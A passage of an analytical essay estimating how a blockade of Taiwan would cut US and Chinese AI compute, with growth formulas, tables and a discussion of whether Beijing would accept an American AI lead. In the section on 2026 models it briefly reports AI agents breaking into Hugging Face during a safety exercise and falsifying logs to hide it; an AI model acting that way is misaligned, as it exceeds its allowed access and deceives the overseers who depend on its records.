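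Epoch's figures support a doubling time of nine months. The value of r is harder to estimate, but for a blockade before 2028 it should be between zero and 0.1, because the only new supply would be chips that don't need CoWoS, whatever chips Intel could package, and any that got past the Chinese forces. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, says less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans use are made in the United States.

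A value of 0.3 might be possible around 2030. About 30% of the plants TSMC is now planning are abroad, although some are in Japan. The upper limit for the first Arizona fab, 14 million H100-equivalents, is similarly about a third of what the United States would add in 2027 at the present rate of growth.

| Doubling time | New supply that continues | Share of normal compute after 12 months | After 24 months |
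|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | None | 40% | 16% |
| 9 months | 10% | 46% | 24% |
| 9 months | 30% | 58% | 41% |
| 7 months | 10% | 37% | 18% |
| 12 months | 10% | 55% | 33% |

The length of the blockade matters most. If the stock of compute would normally double every nine months and 10% of supply continues, the United States would still have 82% of its normal compute after three months, but only 24% after two years. In the first year, the growth rate and the surviving supply matter about equally, because changing either across the range in the table changes the share of normal compute by 18 percentage points. By the end of the second year, the surviving supply matters more. The share can never fall below r, the fraction of supply that continues, however fast the stock would have grown, so packaging plants in Arizona would help most in a long blockade.

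The formula overstates the share in the 30% case, because holding r at 0.3 requires the surviving factories to expand as fast as the whole industry would have without a blockade. If they instead keep producing 30% of what the United States was adding when the blockade began, the share after two years is about 25% rather than 41%.

The formula does not include the American share of world compute. Having 72% rather than 50% of the world's AI chips would change how the United States compares with China, but not the proportion of its own future compute it would lose.

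### What the formula leaves out

The loss would start later than the formula assumes, because many chips would already have left Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia and other sellers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server maker. The server maker then has to build the chips into servers, which data centres can take weeks or months more to install. Nvidia also holds unsold stock, which Epoch does not count. If these chips kept deliveries normal for three months and deliveries then stopped, the United States would have 50% of its normal compute after a year instead of 40%, and 20% after two years instead of 16%.

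Existing chips would also wear out. Epoch ignores retirements because older chips make up so little of a fast-growing stock, but that reasoning is weaker in a blockade because few new chips would arrive and the average age would rise. Still, if 5% of the chips failed each year, the 46% in the table would fall only to about 44%. Owners would probably also repair machines they would normally replace.

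A bigger problem is that the H100-equivalent measures calculating speed, while newer chips have improved even more in other ways. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also need to move a lot of data between chips and memory. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for ordinary compute. At that rate, and with 10% of supply continuing, after a year the United States would have only 30% of the capacity for running agents that it would have had without a blockade.

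The leading AI companies could lose a smaller share of their compute than the country as a whole, because they use only part of the country's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, around a ninth of the world total. Companies used much of the rest for other work, such as choosing advertisements at Meta or answering searches at Google. Cloud companies could move chips from other customers to AI developers, or the government could order them to.

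Reallocating existing computing power could have kept one company growing at its usual pace for about a year, but not for two, and would have left much less for everyone else. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Another fourfold increase would have taken it to nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, when the whole United States had about 11 million. A further fourfold increase would have taken it to 27 million. Nor could reallocation have kept OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all growing at their usual pace for a year.

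Better algorithms would let American AI developers do more with the chips they had. If improvements in algorithms doubled what a given amount of compute could achieve each year, and 10% of new chips still arrived, developers could do 2.3 times as much after a year of blockade as at its start. Without the blockade, they would have the same algorithms and 2.5 times as many chips as at the start, so they could do five times as much. The blockade would therefore reduce what they could do by the same proportion as it reduced their compute. The loss would be larger if having less compute also meant that they ran fewer experiments and improved their algorithms more slowly.

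A financial collapse could make recovery harder. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in mid-2026 the spending of the five largest American cloud and technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They would then need to borrow or draw down savings to keep building at that pace. A 2022 industry report that Jacobs cites projected an 11% fall in American output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving, and lenders might well lend less in such a slump. The existing chips would still work, and would probably rent for more because they were scarce, but companies might cancel the data centres meant for the next ones. However, if the AI boom was about to end anyway, the stock of chips would have grown more slowly even without a blockade, and the United States would lose less computing power than the table suggests.

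A complete six-month halt in deliveries would leave the United States with 63% of its normal compute. If TSMC had kept expanding during the blockade and sales immediately returned to their old path, the share would recover to about 91% over the next 18 months. If the industry had to restart from where it stopped, American compute would remain six months behind and the share would stay at 63%. Damage to the fabs would be far worse. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic forecast that world processor production could be depressed for 15 years.

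### Would a blockade come too late?

Some people argue that a blockade could not stop an American breakthrough if AI progress was already very fast. The installed chips would keep working, and the decisive advances might come before the shortage of new chips had much effect.

The figures partly support this. Even if no new chips arrived, the United States would still have 80% of its normal compute after three months, 63% after six, and half after nine. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider a tenfold acceleration of AI research, which would fit two and a half years of ordinary progress into three months. A blockade that began once this acceleration was under way would reduce American compute by only a fifth in its first three months.

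But the acceleration might depend on new chips. Automated researchers would need compute both to run and to do experiments, so with no new chips, adding more of them would leave less compute for each one's experiments. Newer chips have also improved fastest at running this kind of AI system. At Epoch's rate for AI agents, American capacity would fall to half its normal level in about five and a half months. Nobody yet knows how far AI research could speed up on a fixed stock of chips, so the argument is strongest if the United States already had enough compute to complete the breakthrough when the blockade began.

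If AI progress takes years, a blockade would have time to take effect. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* (2025) reports that Washington had come to take seriously the idea that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2029. If a blockade began at the start of 2027 and 10% of new supply continued, the United States would have about a quarter of its normal compute after two years. The blockade would also begin a year before Amkor expects to package chips in Arizona. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the new American factories will make much difference before competition with China reaches a decisive stage, which would leave the United States most exposed in the years when compute matters most.

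A war could also start for reasons unconnected with AI. The LessWrong post argues that this could happen well before either government expected AGI, in which case the loss of chips would delay AI development. A blockade could come too late only if it was meant to stop a breakthrough. To halve American compute by a particular date, such a blockade would have to begin at least nine months earlier, or more than ten months earlier if a tenth of new supply continued, so Beijing would have to act while the breakthrough was still a forecast.

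## How much a blockade would hold back Chinese AI

A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the foreign AI chips that reach China, because TSMC makes those too. But by the end of 2026, American and Chinese regulators had already closed or narrowed most of China's ways of getting them. The damage to Chinese AI would therefore depend more on China's own chip factories, which buy their foreign machines and chemicals mainly from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States.

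China starts with far fewer chips than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that it has about 10% of the world's AI compute, which comes to roughly 2 million H100-equivalents as of March 2026. Two analyses in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, each reached about 2.8 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* worked from the supply of chips, and a companion analysis worked from demand. The companion analysis warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

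Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025 and falling. It counts purchases by mainland customers, so it probably misses many smuggled chips.

### Nvidia chips, licensed and smuggled

The US government lets Nvidia sell China only its weaker or older AI chips. The main one in 2025 was the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export controls. An H20 calculates about 15% as fast as an H100, so even large numbers of them added little to China's total as Epoch measures it. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, and in August Chinese regulators told companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*.

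The H200 was a much better offer. It calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, although The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering applications to export it to China case by case. Exporters had to show that the sales would not reduce supply for American customers, and they could send China no more than half the amount they sold in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters could measure this limit by number of chips or by total performance.

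Few Nvidia H200 chips reached the mainland. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. Beijing approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

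Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $2.4 billion would buy only roughly 100,000. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the count may be too high.

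A blockade would stop production of new H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, as Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes. But Nvidia has no current plans to send China any more. The chips in Hong Kong are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing has kept them out of the mainland because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. During a blockade, it would have good reason to let them in. If there really are 600,000, they would add between a fifth and a third to China's stock.

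Smuggling has probably brought China far more compute than licensed H200 sales have. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in through 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One route may run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

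In a blockade, smugglers would soon run out of new chips to divert. They could still buy used servers from data centres in other countries, but the owners would want a very high price for machines they could not replace. American officials would also have a stronger reason to look for smugglers. Probably no more than a small part of this trade would survive the first few months.

### Compute rented abroad

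Chinese companies have also used advanced chips outside China. American rules stopped them from buying the chips for data centres in other countries, but they could apparently rent time on chips that someone else owned. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand moved there from China. ByteDance and Alibaba were training models in South-East Asian data centres by late 2025.

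The amount of US compute that Chinese companies rent is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling, based on what American cloud companies have left after supplying American AI labs. If China has 2 million H100-equivalents at home, rented chips could make up between a quarter and four-fifths of the compute its companies can use.

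A blockade would not affect those data centres, but sanctions could. A cloud company can close a customer's account in minutes, so China could lose rented compute long before it ran short of new chips. The cloud companies could then offer the same chips to American customers, which would offset a little of the United States' losses from the blockade.

Washington has already begun to restrict Chinese companies' renting of AI chips abroad. Its rule of November 2026 applies to data centres that let Chinese companies use more than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and operators already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The threshold applies to linked data centres as a group, according to National Law Review, and the rule can cover chips that are already installed. If the rule works, Chinese companies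 will have much less rented compute to lose to wartime sanctions.

Chips that Chinese companies own abroad would be harder to switch off. A gap in the American rules let their foreign subsidiaries buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence for about a year, until the Commerce Department closed it in May 2026. 世界新聞網's *美封堵漏洞 阻Nvidia、AMD高階AI晶片出貨中國境外中企* cites an industry source who thought the exports might have reached hundreds of thousands of chips. The department did not tell data centres to stop using those chips. Washington would probably need help from the host countries' governments to shut them down during a blockade.

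### Chips made by TSMC, and the proposal to stop ordering them

Huawei has been unable to order advanced chips from TSMC openly since 2020, but it obtained some through intermediaries. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls this TSMC's "secret pipeline" to China. Public estimates put the total at more than 2 million dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C processor uses two dies and has about 80% of an H100's speed, so 2 million dies would provide at most the computing power of 800,000 H100s. Because those dies are already in China, a blockade would not deprive Huawei of them.

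Other Chinese designers kept some access to TSMC until November 2026. The Standard's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who said that some could still use its 7-nanometre process, which can make AI chips. TSMC had been allowed to check for itself whether a design was slow enough to fall outside the export controls. The November rule ended that arrangement for the affected customers, and TSMC suspended their orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless they got an American licence. They can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but only without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Reuters could not verify how the 7-nanometre orders had worked, and it gave no volumes.

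Beijing had considered ending such orders itself. In July 2026, *China weighs blocking the West from its best AI* (Tanna 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese commerce ministry was consulting technology companies on new export controls. One proposal, meant to keep Chinese technology from the West, would have barred overseas chipmakers, including TSMC, from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. Xataka's *China va a hacer todo lo posible por ganar la carrera* pointed out that these companies would then have to rely on Chinese foundries that were not ready for the extra demand.

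The ban did not appear in the draft that the ministry published on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They include the technology for designing AI chips with dies placed side by side or stacked. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, in the state newspaper Global Times, this technology would be restricted rather than banned, so a company would need a licence to send it abroad. However, the commerce ministry promised in a statement that day that licences would be automatic when the purpose was to have chips made at a foreign foundry.

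The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* reports that Beijing was expected to adopt the draft by the end of the year. The exemption suggests Beijing still wanted Chinese companies to use foreign foundries if they could. That counts against Sherry Hsiao's view, based on the July proposal, that China already assumed it would have to do without Taiwan's chipmaking.

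A month later, the American rule stopped many of the orders that Beijing had allowed. A blockade would now deprive China of few new AI chips from TSMC, unless Washington relaxes the rule or Chinese designers find a way around it.

### What Chinese factories produce

Chinese foundries could keep making AI chips during a blockade. The largest, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes dies for Huawei's Ascend processors. Alibaba has also designed an AI chip to be made in Chinese fabs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

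Their output is small by American standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The world's stock of AI compute was 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, companies will add about 24 million during 2026. If Nvidia makes two-thirds of that, Huawei will make at most about 650,000. Other Chinese designers will add to this, but Huawei is the largest. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the estimated computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

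At 650,000 chips a year, Huawei alone would need about three years to double China's stock. Counting chips also overstates how useful the new ones would be. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them.

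Beijing seems willing to accept slower chips and higher electricity use in return for an AI industry that can run without outside suppliers, as the technology consultancy Creative Strategies argues in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Such an industry would be useful preparation for a blockade, but the export controls alone give Beijing ample reason to want one.

### The machines and materials they import

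Chinese fabs make their most advanced chips with older lithography machines from ASML, which has never shipped its newest machines, those that use extreme ultraviolet light, to China. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet made a chip, according to an account SoylentNews reposted in early 2026. The government has told chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for half of their new capacity, so foreign companies could still supply much of the rest.

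American rules already cover most of these sales. Under rules issued in December 2024, the United States claims authority over any foreign-made chipmaking tool that contains an American chip, and Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that officials presume every tool contains one. But the rules restrict sales of only some kinds of tool throughout China. They restrict most others only at particular fabs that the US government has linked to advanced chips.

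After a blockade, Washington could extend the restrictions to every Chinese fab and press its allies to stop servicing machines and supplying chemicals. Japan and the Netherlands would have to agree to much of this. They would lose a lot of business, and Beijing could retaliate by withholding rare earths.

How quickly Chinese chip output fell would depend on what the allies cut off and how much the fabs had stored. Chinese companies do not disclose their stocks. Photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid used to print circuit patterns, would probably run out first. Japanese companies make most of the grades needed for advanced chips. Photoresist also usually deteriorates within a year, so fabs cannot store enough for a long war. Fabs with a six-month supply might produce normally until it ran out and then have to stop most advanced production. Chinese suppliers could replace some of the photoresist,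 but engineers usually need months to adapt a manufacturing process to a new one.

Losing spare parts and servicing would cause a slower decline. Fabs keep some parts in stock and can take others from idle machines. How much a fab suffers can depend heavily on whether it is already running. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, was still preparing its first plant for production when American suppliers withdrew in 2018, and it had to stop. YMTC, another Chinese memory maker, already had a working plant when American engineers left in 2022. It cut jobs and delayed its expansion, but it kept making chips. SMIC is much more like YMTC, so its existing lines could probably run for a year or more without foreign engineers, with output falling as machines broke down.

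A ban on new machines would not reduce output at first, but it would make growth much harder. High-bandwidth memory is a more immediate limit on AI chips. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, which leaves Huawei dependent on old stocks, smuggled memory and what Chinese companies can make. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be only around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, that would still be about one and a half times what Huawei makes now, so Huawei's output would grow, but much more slowly than it would with foreign memory.

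A blockade could even make foreign memory easier to obtain illegally, because South Korean producers would have lost their customers in Taiwan and would have a lot of memory to sell.

### The ratio between the two countries

The effect on the American lead depends on how much both stocks grow. Let R be the American stock divided by the Chinese stock when the blockade begins, and let C be how many times larger the Chinese stock becomes. With G for normal American growth and r for the fraction of new American supply that continues, the ratio at a later date is:

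ratio = R × (1 + r(G − 1)) / C

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States starts with eight times as much compute as China, that the American stock normally doubles every ten months and the Chinese stock every year, and that a tenth of new American supply survives the blockade. After 24 months, the ratio would be about 10.6 to 1 without a blockade and 2.9 to 1 with one. If sanctions lengthened China's doubling time to 18 months, the ratio with a blockade would be 4.5 to 1.

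The 2.9 figure is almost certainly too favourable to China, because it assumes that a blockade would not slow Chinese growth. China would need 2 million more H100-equivalents to double a stock of 2 million in a year. Huawei makes at most a third of that. The rest would have to be foreign chips, most of which TSMC makes.

Epoch's figures allow a better estimate, with a starting ratio of 7.2 to 1 and a normal American doubling time of nine months. The table again assumes that a tenth of new American supply survives. Its last two rows use the rough figure of 650,000 H100-equivalents a year for Huawei.

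| China's supply | Ratio after 24 months without a blockade | With a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Stock doubles every 12 months | 11.4 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stock doubles every 18 months | 18 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Huawei's 2026 level of output only | 28 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| Huawei's output stops after six months | Not applicable | 9.5 to 1 |

A blockade would probably move China down the table. If China's stock would otherwise have doubled every year, but it had to rely on Huawei during the blockade, the American lead after two years would be 6.7 to 1 instead of 11.4 to 1. The lead at the start is 7.2 to 1, so on these assumptions a blockade would stop it from growing but would not close much of it. Letting in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong would reduce the lead to 5.7 to 1.

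If the latest American controls limited China to Huawei's output in peacetime, the ratio would reach 28 to 1 after two years without a blockade. China would then have little foreign supply to lose, and a blockade would reduce the ratio by three-quarters. Tight export controls therefore widen the American lead and increase how much of it a blockade could remove. This comparison does not test whether selling China more chips would make Beijing more cautious.

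The result could reverse if much more chipmaking survived outside Taiwan. If 30% of normal American supply continued and China had only Huawei's output, the ratio after two years would be 11.4 to 1, the same as without a blockade. If Huawei's production also stopped after six months, the ratio would be 16 to 1, and China's own blockade would have left it further behind. But if the surviving factories did not expand during the blockade, the first ratio would be only about 6.8 to 1.

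The estimates of China's stock matter less. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million would give a starting ratio of about 5.2 to 1. With only Huawei's output, the ratio would be 5.4 to 1 after two years of blockade, compared with 8.2 to 1 without a blockade if China's stock doubled every year. None of these ratios includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If those companies now rent a great deal and sanctions cut them off, they would immediately fall much further behind than the table shows.

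### Absolute and relative losses

If China falls back on Huawei's output, a blockade would leave it with about 3.3 million H100-equivalents after two years instead of 8.1 million, a loss of nearly 60%. The United States would lose about 76% of the compute it would otherwise have had, so despite its own loss China would end up closer to the United States in compute than it would have been without a blockade.

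People who say that a blockade would set back Chinese AI are often right that China would do worse than it would without one, but that does not mean China would fall further behind the United States. The United States would lose more compute than China, but that does not mean China would catch up, because the United States would still have nearly seven times as much.

China would care most about its compute relative to that of the United States if it fears a decisive American lead, but more about the 4.8 million H100-equivalents it had lost if it wants AI to raise productivity at home. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This figure covers chips used across the economy, because Epoch traced them through tables of what each industry buys from the others. So China could narrow the gap in AI compute and still suffer more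 economic damage than the United States from the chip shortage.

China would also have enough compute to keep training models as large as its present ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. 20,000 H100s, or 1% of China's stock, could do that in a month at 40% of their maximum speed. The shortage would have more effect on China's ability to train much larger models, run many experiments at once and serve large numbers of users.

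The argument that China would fall further behind is stronger over a decade. If fighting destroyed TSMC's fabs, the United States and its allies could rebuild the industry with machines and materials they make themselves, while China would also have to find replacements for those machines and materials. This applies mainly to an invasion, though. If a blockade left the fabs intact, American supply could recover once the blockade ended, and the allies might keep their sanctions on China for years afterwards.

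*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of its compute advantage in a war, though this is uncertain because it depends heavily on how quickly each country can expand its own production. It also suggests that Beijing might use a blockade to bargain, a possibility that none of these calculations include. Washington might agree to loosen the export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for ending the blockade. China could then have a better supply of chips than it had before.

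## Whether Beijing would accept an American lead

People who say that Beijing would not accept an American lead in AI could mean that China will train better models, or that it will go to war. China is plainly trying to catch up, but the argument about Taiwan needs much more than that. Beijing could respond to a lead in at least five ways, and it can combine them:

1. Tolerate the lead, and make do with models that are some months behind.
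2. Try to catch up, by building its own chips and models or by copying American ones.
3. Bargain for limits on what both countries build, or for looser export controls.
4. Interfere covertly, for example by damaging a training run or a data centre's power supply in a way that it can deny.
5. Use force, which includes a blockade of Taiwan.

China's reaction to today's lead is poor evidence of how it would react to a decisive one. A lead of a few months does China little harm, and its leaders can hope to close it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in October 2026 that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A decisive lead would remove that hope. Faced with a lead of months, China would build chips, train models and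 complain about export controls whether or not it would fight to prevent a decisive one, so its restraint so far cannot show whether it would fight.

Beijing might also fail to notice a decisive lead until it was too late to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that politicians with no experience of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a war over it less likely. The paper argues that the danger would rise if a country could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But American companies would develop such AI on their own premises, so Chinese leaders would see only the models the companies released and whatever Chinese spies could find out.

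### The case that Beijing wants applications

In January 2026 Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it with the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). But TechRadar reported that he also advised officials to adapt AI tools to local conditions rather than impose them uniformly. That advice fits spreading a useful technology through factories and offices, but has little to do with reaching a breakthrough before a rival.

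Chinese policy documents also emphasize the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy called AI Plus, which covers the use of AI in research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, so China could meet them even if its best model stayed a year behind the best American one.

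Xi had set this direction four months earlier at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's roughly two dozen top leaders. He told them to orient AI towards applications and to make China self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on that session, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writes that Xi uses these meetings to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. Officials would therefore have taken his emphasis on applications as guidance.

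China's current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase translators often render as AGI. One commenter in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, complained that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Another thought the phrase ambiguous. It can mean AGI in the American sense or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that translates, writes code and answers questions. The city government of Beijing used the phrase in 2023 for measures that mostly concerned computing power, data and large language models.

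Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Beijing seems not to care about a race to AGI. He finds this contrast with Washington puzzling because the two governments have similar views of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space.

Some Chinese thinkers doubt that the American approach will work. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist, expects America's AI bubble to burst, according to the translator's introduction to Di's *China’s AI Strategy*. If Xi's advisers agree with him, they have good reason to wait. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also note that Chinese researchers are experimenting with routes to advanced AI other than large language models, including "brain-inspired" designs. A leader who thought the Americans had chosen the wrong route would not be very alarmed by their progress. Yet the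 translator also describes Xi's faith that AI can solve China's problems as messianic, and Xi could expect an enormous amount from AI even if he doubted that AGI was near.

Chinese regulators' decisions about foreign chips also suggest that Chinese leaders do not expect the United States to pull away for good within two or three years. Unlike speeches, these decisions involve giving up computing power. If the leaders expected to fall behind permanently that soon, they would want every usable chip now, but regulators have left Nvidia's H200s waiting in Hong Kong. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Washington had seen a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. Giving up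 compute today for the sake of a domestic industry makes much more sense if the contest will last a decade or more than if it will be over by 2029.

This evidence has two weaknesses, though. Beijing may have refused the chips because it expected Washington to cut off the supply once Chinese companies relied on it. And until recently, those companies could get much of the compute they wanted by renting it abroad or buying smuggled chips, so the refusal set them back less than it seems.

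### The case that Beijing takes AGI seriously

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute that works from Chinese sources, published it in October 2025. The paper argues that the party now sees AGI as attainable and necessary, and is pursuing it while also spreading AI applications.

The second claim is persuasive. Selling AI to factories and hospitals pays for chips, trains engineers and produces data, all of which would also help a country trying to reach AGI. The AI Plus targets are therefore weaker evidence against an interest in AGI than they first appear.

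But part of the evidence for the first claim comes from companies. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, notes that he spelled out his definition and emphasised AI that repeatedly improves itself, so he meant AGI in the American sense. Alibaba sells cloud computing, however, and Wu has customers and investors to impress. The newsletter also reports that Premier Li Qiang met Yan Junjie of the AI company MiniMax early in 2026, a few weeks after MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong. China's leaders do therefore meet the people who build the country's most ambitious models, but this does not show whether they believe AGI is coming soon.

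Several scientists with official positions take superintelligence seriously too, mainly as a danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, collects their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's AI safety association, has warned of "existential risks" and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. In February 2026 he argued for putting safety first in an interview with a commentator from the party's main newspaper. China Daily excerpted the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026), noting that the views were not necessarily its own.

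Yao and Zeng fear losing control of AI, which is different from fearing a permanent American lead. A Chinese leader persuaded by them might conclude that nobody should build superintelligence, and would then have a reason to seek an agreement with Washington. If Washington refused and kept trying to build it, the same belief could lead Beijing to see the American programme as a threat to China's survival.

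### Whether the 2026 models changed its view

Most of these accounts date from before the summer of 2026. That July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time the same month. In September and November, he told Donald Trump that AI must remain under human control. The commerce ministry's draft export controls of October also suggest that it sees Chinese AI as an asset worth keeping from foreigners.

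Each of these events has a more ordinary explanation than rising alarm. Governments restrict exports of many technologies that they do not expect to transform the world. Xi's speech in Shanghai was largely about access. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reports that he warned of "new historical injustices" and urged other countries to seize the opportunity of open models. A contributor to a second DigiChina forum, who attended the conference, described officials choosing their words carefully in one building while crowds across the street looked at humanoid robots.

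The 2026 models could have made Beijing calmer. Leaders who see their own companies catching up, as Moonshot seemed to with its Kimi K3 model, have less reason to fear falling behind permanently. Rendall and his co-authors, who cite events as late as September 2026, still think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Xi and his officials paid more attention to AI's dangers and to American dominance in 2026 than before. The argument about Taiwan holds only if they expect the United States to gain a lead that China could never close, and there is little public evidence that they do.

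### What China has done short of force

Most of China's response to the American lead is an attempt to catch up, and much of it is legal. The government pushes companies to buy Chinese chips, although Chinese factories still make few of them. Chinese AI companies also release open models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Customers can run these models on their own chips, which helps the companies win users abroad despite having less compute. Open models may also force American companies to lower their prices, leaving them less money for data centres. One attendee at the Shanghai conference told Fortune (2026) that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". On that view, China resists American dominance by giving the world another supplier.

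American companies accuse Chinese ones of taking a shortcut called distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller ones, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

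Chinese developers can distill a better model only while they can query it. If an American company kept its best system private and used it to design the next one, they could not copy either system until the company released it. China can therefore stay within months of the models on sale and still fall far behind the best unreleased ones. This is another reason China may not continue to tolerate the present American lead.

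Spies could obtain information that distillation cannot. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking documents about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them.

Rendall and his co-authors mention a view that espionage could make any AI advantage short-lived. If Chinese leaders believe that, they have less need for force, since they could let the Americans pay for a breakthrough and then steal it. A stolen model would be less useful, though, to a country without enough chips to run it. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can fit on a few disks, but running millions of copies of an AI researcher takes a great deal of compute.

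Rare-earth controls are different because they can hurt American industry directly. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and in parts of chipmaking machines. It began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs. That October it announced much wider controls, under which officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce in which China suspended the wider controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own restrictions to thousands of Chinese-owned subsidiaries.

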